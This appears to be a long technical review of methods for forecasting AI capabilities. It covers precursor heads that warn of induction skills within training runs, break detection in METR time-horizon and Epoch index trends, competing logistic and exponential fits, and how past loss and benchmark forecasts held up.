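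Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 small models on text with controlled amounts of repetition to study whether induction heads form at all. When 10% of tokens repeated an earlier token, the heads formed if the same token followed both occurrences at least 30% of the time, but not if this happened only 10% or 20% of the time. A developer could check both rates in the training data before the run.

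Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, returns to the previous-token head and adds a theory of the wait that follows it. A skill needs several parts to line up by chance at once, much as a crystal needs enough atoms in place before it can grow, and getting only some of them right brings no reward. If the skill has K parts, the theory gives

(step at which the skill forms) / (step at which the precursor forms) = e^(β(K−1))

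where β is a constant to measure. For induction K is 2, and five Pythia models gave a ratio of 1.241. Dong froze this number and predicted six other Pythia models. All six came within 25% of the forecast, with a median error of 5%. A model from another family, OLMo-1B, had a ratio of 1.244. As a placebo, Dong made the same kind of forecast from 200 randomly chosen heads, and their error was 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for the real precursor.

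These forecasts were probably easier than they look. Pythia's developers published checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 and none in between. In all five Pythia models Howe examined, the skill was absent at step 512 and present at step 1,000, so the step at which it appeared can only be estimated by interpolation. Someone who ignored the precursor and guessed step 716 for every such model would be off by at most 40%, and usually by much less, because interpolation pulls the estimates towards the middle of the gap. The comparison with random heads shows that the choice of head matters, but a constant guess would have been a harder baseline to beat, and Dong doesn't report one. The OLMo result also can't really be accurate to three digits, because that family's early checkpoints are about 4 billion tokens apart.

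A simpler version of Dong's method is closer to a usable forecast. It uses one attention score from step 512, after 0.36% of training, while the skill is still absent. The six predictions were again off by no more than 25%, with a median error of 12.8%.

Treating the ratio as an observed regularity is safer than relying on Dong's derivation, which assumes that the wait after the precursor is memoryless, like the wait for an atom to decay. If memoryless waits had a median of 975 steps, one in ten would be under 150 steps and one in ten over 3,200, but the leads in Howe's 30 runs all fell between 825 and 1,125. In Dong's own toy experiments, waits were memoryless only for the hardest tasks and nearly constant for the easiest. Induction seems to behave like an easy task, which helps forecasters, because no precursor could precisely predict when a memoryless event will occur.

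Dong also found something like Howe's trap. A 70-million-parameter model that had trained for 3,600 steps on plain text failed to form induction heads even when Dong then added plenty of repeated passages. According to Dong, the model had run out of heads not yet committed to other work. Its previous-token head had kept growing during the plain-text training, so an alarm based on that head alone would have been wrong here too.

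### When the same skill appears at random

Other experiments seem to show that the timing of a skill is a matter of luck. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues tested these models on copying. The model is given a string, followed by the same string without its last token, and has to supply the missing token. The timing varied, as mentioned earlier, and some of the smaller models never learned the skill, while all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million parameters.

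Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found the same split between success and failure at the end of training. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that could do this and models that could not, and the share that could rose gradually with size. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous metric. They also reset the last layers of Qwen2.5, an open language model, in 80 ways and retrained each copy on a mixture with 10% MMLU questions. With 0.5 billion parameters, some copies scored near zero and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion, nearly all reached at least 25%.

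When a scaling curve has only one run per size, the point at which a skill appears can depend on chance. Suppose a small model has a 20% chance of learning a skill, a medium one 50% and a large one 80%. A developer who trains one of each has a 64% chance of seeing a clean jump from failure to success, and the jump is equally likely to come at the medium or the large model. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. In such a case, a forecaster should predict the probability of success at each size.

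Some abrupt changes may give no observable warning, even if their threshold can be calculated in advance. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed how a single attention head learns to copy the previous token. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the head appeared abruptly once the training set reached about 300 sequences, and nothing observable changed beforehand. With a simplified linear kind of attention, the change was more gradual, and theory predicts growing fluctuations before it starts, a type of warning that ecologists also look for. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the abrupt kind is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". But their theory also gives a formula for the threshold that uses properties such as sequence length and vocabulary size, so someone who knows the set-up could calculate the threshold before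 training.

Dong goes too far in calling the clock results a "direct counterexample" to both of these papers. Lavie and colleagues studied the arrival of the previous-token head, while Dong predicts what happens after it arrives. Even if the head's arrival can't be predicted, it could still be used to predict the skill that follows.

The conflict with the Pythia seeds is also smaller than it seems. A skill can arrive at a random step, one nobody could have named before training, and still be predictable from measurements taken during the run. Howe's 30 runs were random in this sense. Baherwani and colleagues report that simple repetition, such as completing "atten" with "tion" after the word has appeared once, emerges early even in small models. But the timing varies between seeds for harder tasks, such as copying a whole string or working out which of two people in a sentence received something.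 Some of that variation comes from the test, because they used a single prompt per task and found that different prompts for the same task could start working at different times.

In the copying task, the previous-token and copying patterns that mattered appeared between the same two checkpoints as the skill, usually 1,000 steps apart, so they gave no visible warning. But Baherwani and colleagues selected heads by how much their change over that interval helped, which would miss a precursor that formed earlier. The checkpoints needed to look for an earlier precursor already exist. A researcher could choose a precursor using five seeds, freeze the rule and forecast the other five. The small models that never learn to copy would serve as blocked runs, so nobody would have to construct them.

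### How far the method reaches

The precise forecasts for individual runs come from two-layer models trained on artificial languages. Dong's models go up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the forecasts tested in advance all concern induction. Even for induction, the ratio may not be constant. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads form earlier in larger Pythia models, whereas Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing of induction heads does not depend on size. If both are right, the gap between the two grows with model size, and a ratio measured on small models will predict induction heads too early in large ones.

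If the ratio of 1.19 held for a dangerous skill that appeared on day 90 of a training run, the alarm would come around day 76. Two weeks is enough time to pause the run and test the model more closely. But the developer would have to know beforehand which circuit to watch, and nobody knows that for most skills of concern. Estimating the rate of false alarms would also require blocked runs, and a developer who can afford only one full-size run would have to do them on much smaller models.

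## Finding and forecasting changes of slope over calendar time

An alarm inside a training run gives days or weeks of warning about one model. Governments and companies plan years ahead, so they usually look at trends over calendar time, where each point represents one of the best AI systems available on a given date.

Calendar trends differ from scaling curves mainly because the training recipe changes from one model to the next. In a scaling experiment, researchers train one design at several sizes they choose, and they can repeat a run if the result looks odd. A calendar trend combines models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 with those of rival companies. These models differ in architecture, data, training method and budget, and researchers can't repeat the history that produced them.

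A break can therefore come from an invention that none of the earlier models on the curve used. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress on several measures sped up around then. Even very precise measurements of GPT-4 could not have revealed this in advance, because OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 that way. Someone might have predicted the change from knowledge of OpenAI's unpublished research, but not from the curve.

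### Two measures that last for years

On many benchmarks, the best models get nearly everything right within a year or two, which is too soon for the scores to show a change of slope. Two longer series avoid this problem.

The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits

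log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which is 2^(α/β). It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

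The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks instead. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI. They assume that a model's score on benchmark b is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b·(C − D_b)))

where C is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b a constant for how steeply scores on it rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models need not have taken the same tests, because other models that took both link them to one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using any information about dates or compute. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. (The published index uses different units.)

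The index and time-horizon series agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69·C − 4.58), where C is the index. The leading models gain an average of 0.55 index units a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 a year, a doubling every four months. It is therefore natural to plot the index itself and the logarithm of the time horizon when looking for a break.

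### Finding a break after it has happened

An analyst can find a change of slope by fitting two straight lines that meet at an unknown date, trying every possible date, and keeping the one with the smallest squared error. Ho and colleagues did this for the leading models and found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. By their conversion formula, the doubling time of the time horizon fell from 6.4 months to 3.3. They had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the slope at least doubled. It rose by a factor of 1.95, so the method narrowly failed to detect a change that later evidence supports.

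They also tested the method on artificial histories, where they knew the right answer. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up together. The noise level affected detection time most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long, while a fourfold or eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a twofold one.

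In histories with no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently doubled its pace, and that the method would detect this 90% of the time. In 100 such situations, there would be 18 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so an alarm would mean only a 37% chance of a real change. With the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, that chance would be 62%, and reaching 90% would require a rate of 2.5%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the chance from 20% to about 4%.

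False alarms are common because a slope measured over a few months is very uncertain. Suppose that one leading model comes out every month and that each index value has a random error of 0.05 units. A slope fitted to twelve models then has a standard error of 0.05 units a year, but a slope fitted to four has one of 0.27. If the old trend was 0.35 units a year, a slope fitted to four models that is twice as steep is only 1.3 standard errors above it. The analyst has also searched for the date that makes the lines before and after it differ most, which makes a false alarm more likely.

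Waiting longer helps, but it means giving up the early warning. A second series would help too if its errors were independent. If two independent methods both gave the alarm in the example above, the chance of a real change would be 58%. But the time horizon and the index mostly cover the same models, so they can easily be wrong together. Ho and colleagues recommend using their method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, not as proof.

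### A break in one score but not in another

A stricter method is to ask how often chance alone would produce so good a fit. The Chow test compares one line with two separate lines, before and after a given date, using

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/2) / (S₂/(n − 4))

where S₁ is the squared error left by one line, S₂ the error left by two, and n the number of models. If the date is unknown, the analyst calculates F for every candidate date and takes the largest value, which statisticians call the sup-F. The largest of many values is often high by luck, so the analyst has to compare it with the largest values from simulated histories that have no break.

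*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies a Chow test for a break at an unknown date to a measure of research judgment. In this benchmark, an AI model chooses experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. The main score is a compute multiplier, the compute the best human expert needed to reach a given result divided by the compute the model needed. Among the 17 models that were at the frontier when released, the test dated a break to 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The probability of such a result by chance was below 0.1%. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) before the break and every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) after it.

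Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, however much compute it took. This score showed no significant break (p = 0.12) and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two measures may differ because results improve quickly at the start of a run and then level off. Once a model is close to the expert's level, a slightly better approach can reach the expert's final result much sooner, so steady gains in quality can suddenly reduce the compute needed. The multiplier also can't distinguish models that fail to match even the expert's first attempt, which could make early progress look slower than it was. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing older models with GPT-4 instead of the expert.

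The break also appears when the multiplier is plotted against the published Epoch index instead of the date. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points after it, so faster progress in general ability can't explain the whole change. For a forecaster, the choice between measuring compute saved and measuring final quality matters more here than the choice of statistical test.

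### The forecast that missed reasoning models

Ho and colleagues tested what their index would have predicted at the start of September 2024, just before o1-preview was released. A straight line through the leading models up to then slightly underestimates the following year's scores. They chose this date because it was about the worst one for a forecaster. OpenAI's o1-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 2.16, compared with 1.81 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out in June. At the pace before the break, that gain would have taken a year. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

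The two-line fit, however, puts the break in April, about five months before the invention that seems to explain it. A sudden jump can make the date too early if the fit requires the lines to meet. If reasoning both raised the index at once and steepened the trend, the later line would start above the earlier one, and extending it backwards would make the two meet before the jump. With the slopes that Ho and colleagues found, a jump of 0.15 units would move the meeting point back by about five months. A search for the cause of a break should therefore allow for an error of several months in its date.

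Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures, including the index and the time horizon. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added the next model and repeated. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration. Two separate lines fit these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. There was a jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

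This is good evidence that a break took place, but a forecaster in August 2024 could not have used the winning curve, because there were no reasoning models to fit a line to. The curve is also less useful for predicting the future than it seems, because several accelerating curves predicted about equally well on any single measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

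### Why early points can't show a ceiling

Most people who expect a slowdown have an S-shaped curve in mind, in which growth is fast at first and then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

h(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where h is the time horizon, K the ceiling, r the early growth rate and t₀ the midpoint, at which h is half of K. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so

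h(t) ≈ K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(r·t)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is approximately exponential. Data from this stage determine the growth rate r and the product K·e^(−r·t₀), but not the ceiling K or the midpoint t₀ separately. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the product is unchanged and the early curve looks the same.

The made-up curves below all double every four months at first.

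| Months from now | No ceiling | Ceiling 16 hours | Ceiling 64 hours | Ceiling 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 64 | 13 | 32 | 60 |
| 36 | 512 | 15.5 | 57 | 341 |

Today the curve with the lowest ceiling is only 6% below pure exponential growth, although its midpoint is 16 months away. The shortfall is 20% two doublings before the midpoint and 50% at the midpoint. Time-horizon measurements are far too imprecise to detect a 6% gap. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Even at the midpoint, a single estimate with this much uncertainty would be compatible with no slowdown, so a forecaster would need estimates for several models to detect one.

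METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve. When only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data can "yield wildly different asymptotes". This is a fair objection to forecasting a particular ceiling, but it also means a good exponential fit is hardly any evidence against a later ceiling.

### Three shapes for the same points

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the midpoint had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR's estimates around that date were 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April), 109 for xAI's Grok 4 (July) and 138 for GPT-5 (August), so the curve's value at the midpoint is roughly 105 minutes. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours.

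They got such an early midpoint because they minimised the squared error in the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, then counts ten times as much as a 100% error on GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons rose roughly in a straight line when plotted in minutes, and a logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the fitted midpoint falls among them.

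When errors are measured in minutes, the logistic curve fits very well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR's curve was never meant to minimise errors in minutes. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale is probably better, because METR's intervals run from about half to about twice the estimate for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the errors are similar in percentage terms, not in minutes.

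The ceiling was also already in doubt when the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include. Its estimate on the task set they used was 289 minutes, well above the ceiling of three and a half hours. But the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes, so this one result was not enough to refute the curve.

Ge and colleagues' other curve has more theory behind it. They treat ability as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, each of which follows its own logistic curve. On a logarithmic axis, the slopes of the two add up. As one technology matures, it adds less to the slope, so the total keeps growing quickly only if a new technology takes over. Base models passed their midpoint in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels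 off. METR's long-run trend, starting from about an hour in early 2025, would be near 5.5 hours by then. Since reasoning would have made about half its contribution by that point, the total could at most roughly double, to perhaps 12 hours.

Their stated aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth" rather than to make a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They showed that a forecaster can get a plateau from the same data points. But their plateau applies only if no major breakthrough arrives, and they set no test for what would count as one, so a supporter could explain away any amount of later growth by attributing it to a breakthrough.

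Other forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, in which AI increasingly speeds up AI research. Some data supported this expectation. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

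If doublings keep getting shorter by a fixed percentage, the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 40 months in total. If each takes only 5% less, the total is 80 months. The two curves are hard to tell apart from early data, because the first three doublings take 10.8 months in one case and 11.4 in the other. Forecasts of a runaway acceleration therefore have much the same weakness as forecasts of a ceiling.

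### How the forecasts turned out

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The table compares these figures with the curves' forecasts. The exponential forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 and use doubling times that METR published in January 2026 for three periods.

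| Curve | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, single logistic | At most about 3.5 hours |
| Ge and colleagues, base models and reasoning | At most about 12 hours |
| Exponential, trend since 2019 (196 days) | 19 hours |
| Exponential, trend since 2023 (131 days) | 37 hours |
| Exponential, trend since 2024 (89 days) | About 90 hours |
| Measured | Up to 27 hours |

The single logistic curve is clearly wrong. The level alone is weaker evidence against the version with two technologies, because the new tasks may give different horizons from the old ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move all horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while none of the variations tested moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. The growth rate is therefore the better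 test. On a logistic curve, the doubling time is twice its starting length by the midpoint and keeps lengthening. A doubling time of 3.6 months in late 2026 shows no sign of this.

The exponential was the best-performing shape, but a forecaster using it still had to choose a growth rate. Forecasts based on the three periods differ by almost a factor of five, depending on how much weight the forecaster gave the 2024 break. The measured doubling time, about 110 days, is close to the more recent trends and much shorter than the long-run one. Starting from 320 minutes, it would imply 54 hours by November 2026, twice the measured figure. The change of tasks or the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5 may explain that gap. Starting from the bottom of that model's interval, the same growth gives 29 hours.

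*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how a single noisy measurement can mislead. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% interval from about 15 to 40 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then raised the forecast to over 100 hours, partly because AI agents had completed some well-specified projects that would take people weeks. On the measurements available in November, the January forecast looks better than the revised one. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Cotra was guessing at the horizon on tasks like METR's old ones and doubted that anyone would be able to measure it. METR also warned that its old tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

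The curve from *AI 2027* was too steep at first. Readers of the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that its faster-than-exponential line reached a time horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes that August, and Bengio and colleagues put the best systems of the year at 20 to 30 minutes, so the line was at least eight times too high.

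*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It compares the *AI 2027* curve with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own research work, and finds the curve more than 100 times too high at an 80% success rate. This is a serious reason not to read the time horizon as the length of real job that AI can take over. It is weaker evidence about the trend on METR's tasks, which are tidier than real work and have answers that a computer can check. Even METR's new results differ by type of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

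The mechanism behind *AI 2027* has more support than its curve. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found this acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index and thought AI had probably caused much of it, but had no decisive evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's wider estimate that the pace has roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

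That acceleration and the break in research judgment both date from late 2025, but the time horizon doesn't clearly show another break then, because its new doubling time of 110 days is between the 89 and 131 days METR had already measured. A forecaster could reasonably treat a break in late 2025 as likely for Anthropic's models and for experiment design, but unproven for software tasks in general.

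### When the measure itself bends

A change in how the vertical axis is measured can also create an apparent break. METR's January update added 73 tasks and removed 15. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. (The new estimates also covered fewer models.) This apparent speed-up of about a quarter is far smaller than the one in 2024, but an analyst who joined old results to new could easily mistake it for a real one.

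The conversion from human time to difficulty is another source of error. METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating the shape of the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A system that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to being able to do 30-minute tasks, but it needs much more improvement to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase.

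This can create two false breaks. Suppose an AI's ability rises steadily, at a rate that normally doubles its horizon every six months. Going from 2 to 32 minutes takes four doublings, or two years. If difficulty rises with task length only a quarter as fast as usual over that range, the AI crosses it in six months. Its horizon would start growing four times as fast at 2 minutes and return to its usual rate at 32, even though its ability rose at the same rate throughout.

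The leading models crossed the flat stretch around the time of the 2024 break. METR's revised time-horizon estimates are 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Some of the acceleration in the time horizon therefore probably comes from the scale. The scale can't explain all of it, because growth should then have slowed once models passed 30 minutes, and it has not. The Epoch index, which doesn't use human times, also shows a break in 2024.

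However, the index has no natural unit either. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure works like a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same increase in heat. Without such a scale, an analyst can stretch or squeeze the vertical axis until almost any steadily rising trend looks straight, accelerating or slowing. Stretching the axis doesn't change dates, so a forecaster can avoid much of the problem by predicting a date instead of a slope, such as the date by which a public model will complete half of a fixed set of 40-hour tasks.

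## How well past extrapolations have held up

Forecasters have a track record on pretraining loss, scores on particular tasks, and the best score any AI system will reach by a given date. The loss forecasts have been very accurate, and the others much less reliable. Very few forecasts of any kind tested whether someone could predict a break.

### Pretraining loss

The best-known successful extrapolation is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, without using any results from that run.

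Three research groups have since run similar tests and published their prediction errors. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) predicts the loss of a small model trained on 32 times the compute-optimal amount of text. *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fits a new formula, Farseer, to about 1,000 language models trained for the purpose. *Predict before you train* (Uslu, Nachman and Ré, 2026) studies transformers used in particle physics to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions.

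| Forecast | Target's compute, relative to the fitted models | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | At least 10,000× | "High accuracy", no figure |
| Gadre and colleagues, 1.4 billion parameters | About 300× | 0.7% |
| Uslu and colleagues, five models | 5× to 113× | 0.02% to 0.66% |
| Li and colleagues, 25.1 billion parameters | More than 10× | 0.47% |

In each case, a single smooth law fit both the small models and the target model, so none of these forecasts had to extrapolate across a break.

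The percentage errors also make the predictions look slightly better than they are, because loss changes slowly with compute. The smallest and largest of Uslu and colleagues' five test models had losses of 0.786 and 0.758, only 3.5% apart, although the larger one took 24 times the compute. On that scale, an error of 0.66% is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 1.8. Their law predicted that the loss would fall by 0.024 between the two models, and it fell by 0.028. That is still accurate enough for planning a budget. They could not determine the loss floor, which might be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2, but this did not visibly hurt the predictions at 113 times the compute.

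The choice of formula mattered more for Li and colleagues, who proposed one called Farseer. The usual formula, from Hoffmann and colleagues, assumes that extra data help small and large models at the same rate. Farseer drops this assumption but uses nine constants instead of five. On six targets its average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the older formula. A forecaster who trusted the older formula would have seen some models deviate from the predicted curve and might have mistaken the poor fit for a break.

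Errors were also larger when the extrapolation went further. When Li and colleagues predicted the loss of models with 6.4 billion parameters from models with up to 5.4 billion, the error was 0.06%. When they used only models with up to 1.9 billion, the error was ten times as large.

### Scores on particular tasks

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on the HumanEval programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and recorded the predictions before training finished. It took minus the logarithm of the success rate, as Hu and colleagues did later, and found that the average over problems fell roughly as a power law in compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It plotted only the prediction for the third-easiest group, which it describes as very accurate. It says the other predictions were almost as good,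 except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. It gives no numerical errors.

The method only works if every model in the fit has solved every problem at least once, given enough attempts. The forecast therefore covered problems that small models could already sometimes solve, and excluded any that GPT-4 was the first to solve.

On another task, extending the trend would have predicted the wrong direction of change. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, whatever its outcome. (Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad bet, even for the winner.) The task came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict, and does not report having forecast the reversal.

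Irregular curves like this are common. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues took the 46 tasks Gadre and colleagues had used to test their models and sorted the curves of score against pretraining loss into six categories.

| Category | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a simple curve, which a transformation makes straight |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
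| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relationship to loss |
| Breakthrough | It improves abruptly, along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate |

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. That figure describes how tidy the curves look with all the points plotted, which is an easier test than forecasting. Someone with results from only the small models would also have had to guess which tasks would have tidy curves.

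A wider range of models might have raised the figure, however, because a curve can look trendless when all the models have similar losses. Lourie and colleagues found an example when they compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those from a second collection of models. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but not in the second collection, where losses varied little. The trend differed on three of the ten tasks the two collections shared. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved smoothly in the second collection, where the models had more answers to choose from. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and in how noisy they were.

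The text used to measure loss can also change how models compare. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The RedPajama models did better at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on program code, probably because RedPajama contains a lot of code, so its models predict code well for their general ability. Anyone forecasting that a skill will appear at a loss of 2.2 therefore has to specify the text used to measure the loss as well as the training recipe.

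Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the probability that a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 15% to 35%. The loss on the right answer improves, but the score on that question drops from 1 to 0.

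Gadre and colleagues had themselves found single tasks hard to predict, and their claim was about the average over 17 of the tasks. They used experiments with a twentieth of the compute to predict the average error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on each of three datasets. The predictions missed by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true value. For HellaSwag alone, a test of common sense about everyday events, they missed by 26%, 80% and 82%.

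Averaging across tasks helps because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it also hides breaks. If one task in 17 jumped from 25% to 75% correct, the average would rise by only 3 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues also picked only tasks on which at least one small model already scored 10 points above chance, which excluded the tasks most likely to break later.

The average was also predictable only over a fairly short range of compute. The fit that converts loss into task scores included one model with 1.4 billion parameters. When Gadre and colleagues removed that model, the target's compute went from 20 times that of the fitted models to about 240 times, and the smallest of the three errors rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

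### Forecasts for a given date

A forecast for a date also depends on what developers do in the meantime. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested their six forecasting methods on 38 models, split into four groups by order of release. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

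| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through human ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through scores on other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The method they chose, from release date through human ratings, was only the second best, but nearly all the leading models had public ratings.

They made forecasts for January 2026 on three benchmarks. A survey asked 421 people to forecast scores on the same three benchmarks, and two others, for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how the survey's forecasts turned out. The score below for the best agents on SWE-bench Verified also appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The score for simple agents comes from a February 2026 leaderboard, reproduced by the programmer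 Simon Willison, on which every model is run in the same minimal set-up.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 85% or 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agents | 54% or 55% | – | 76.8% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
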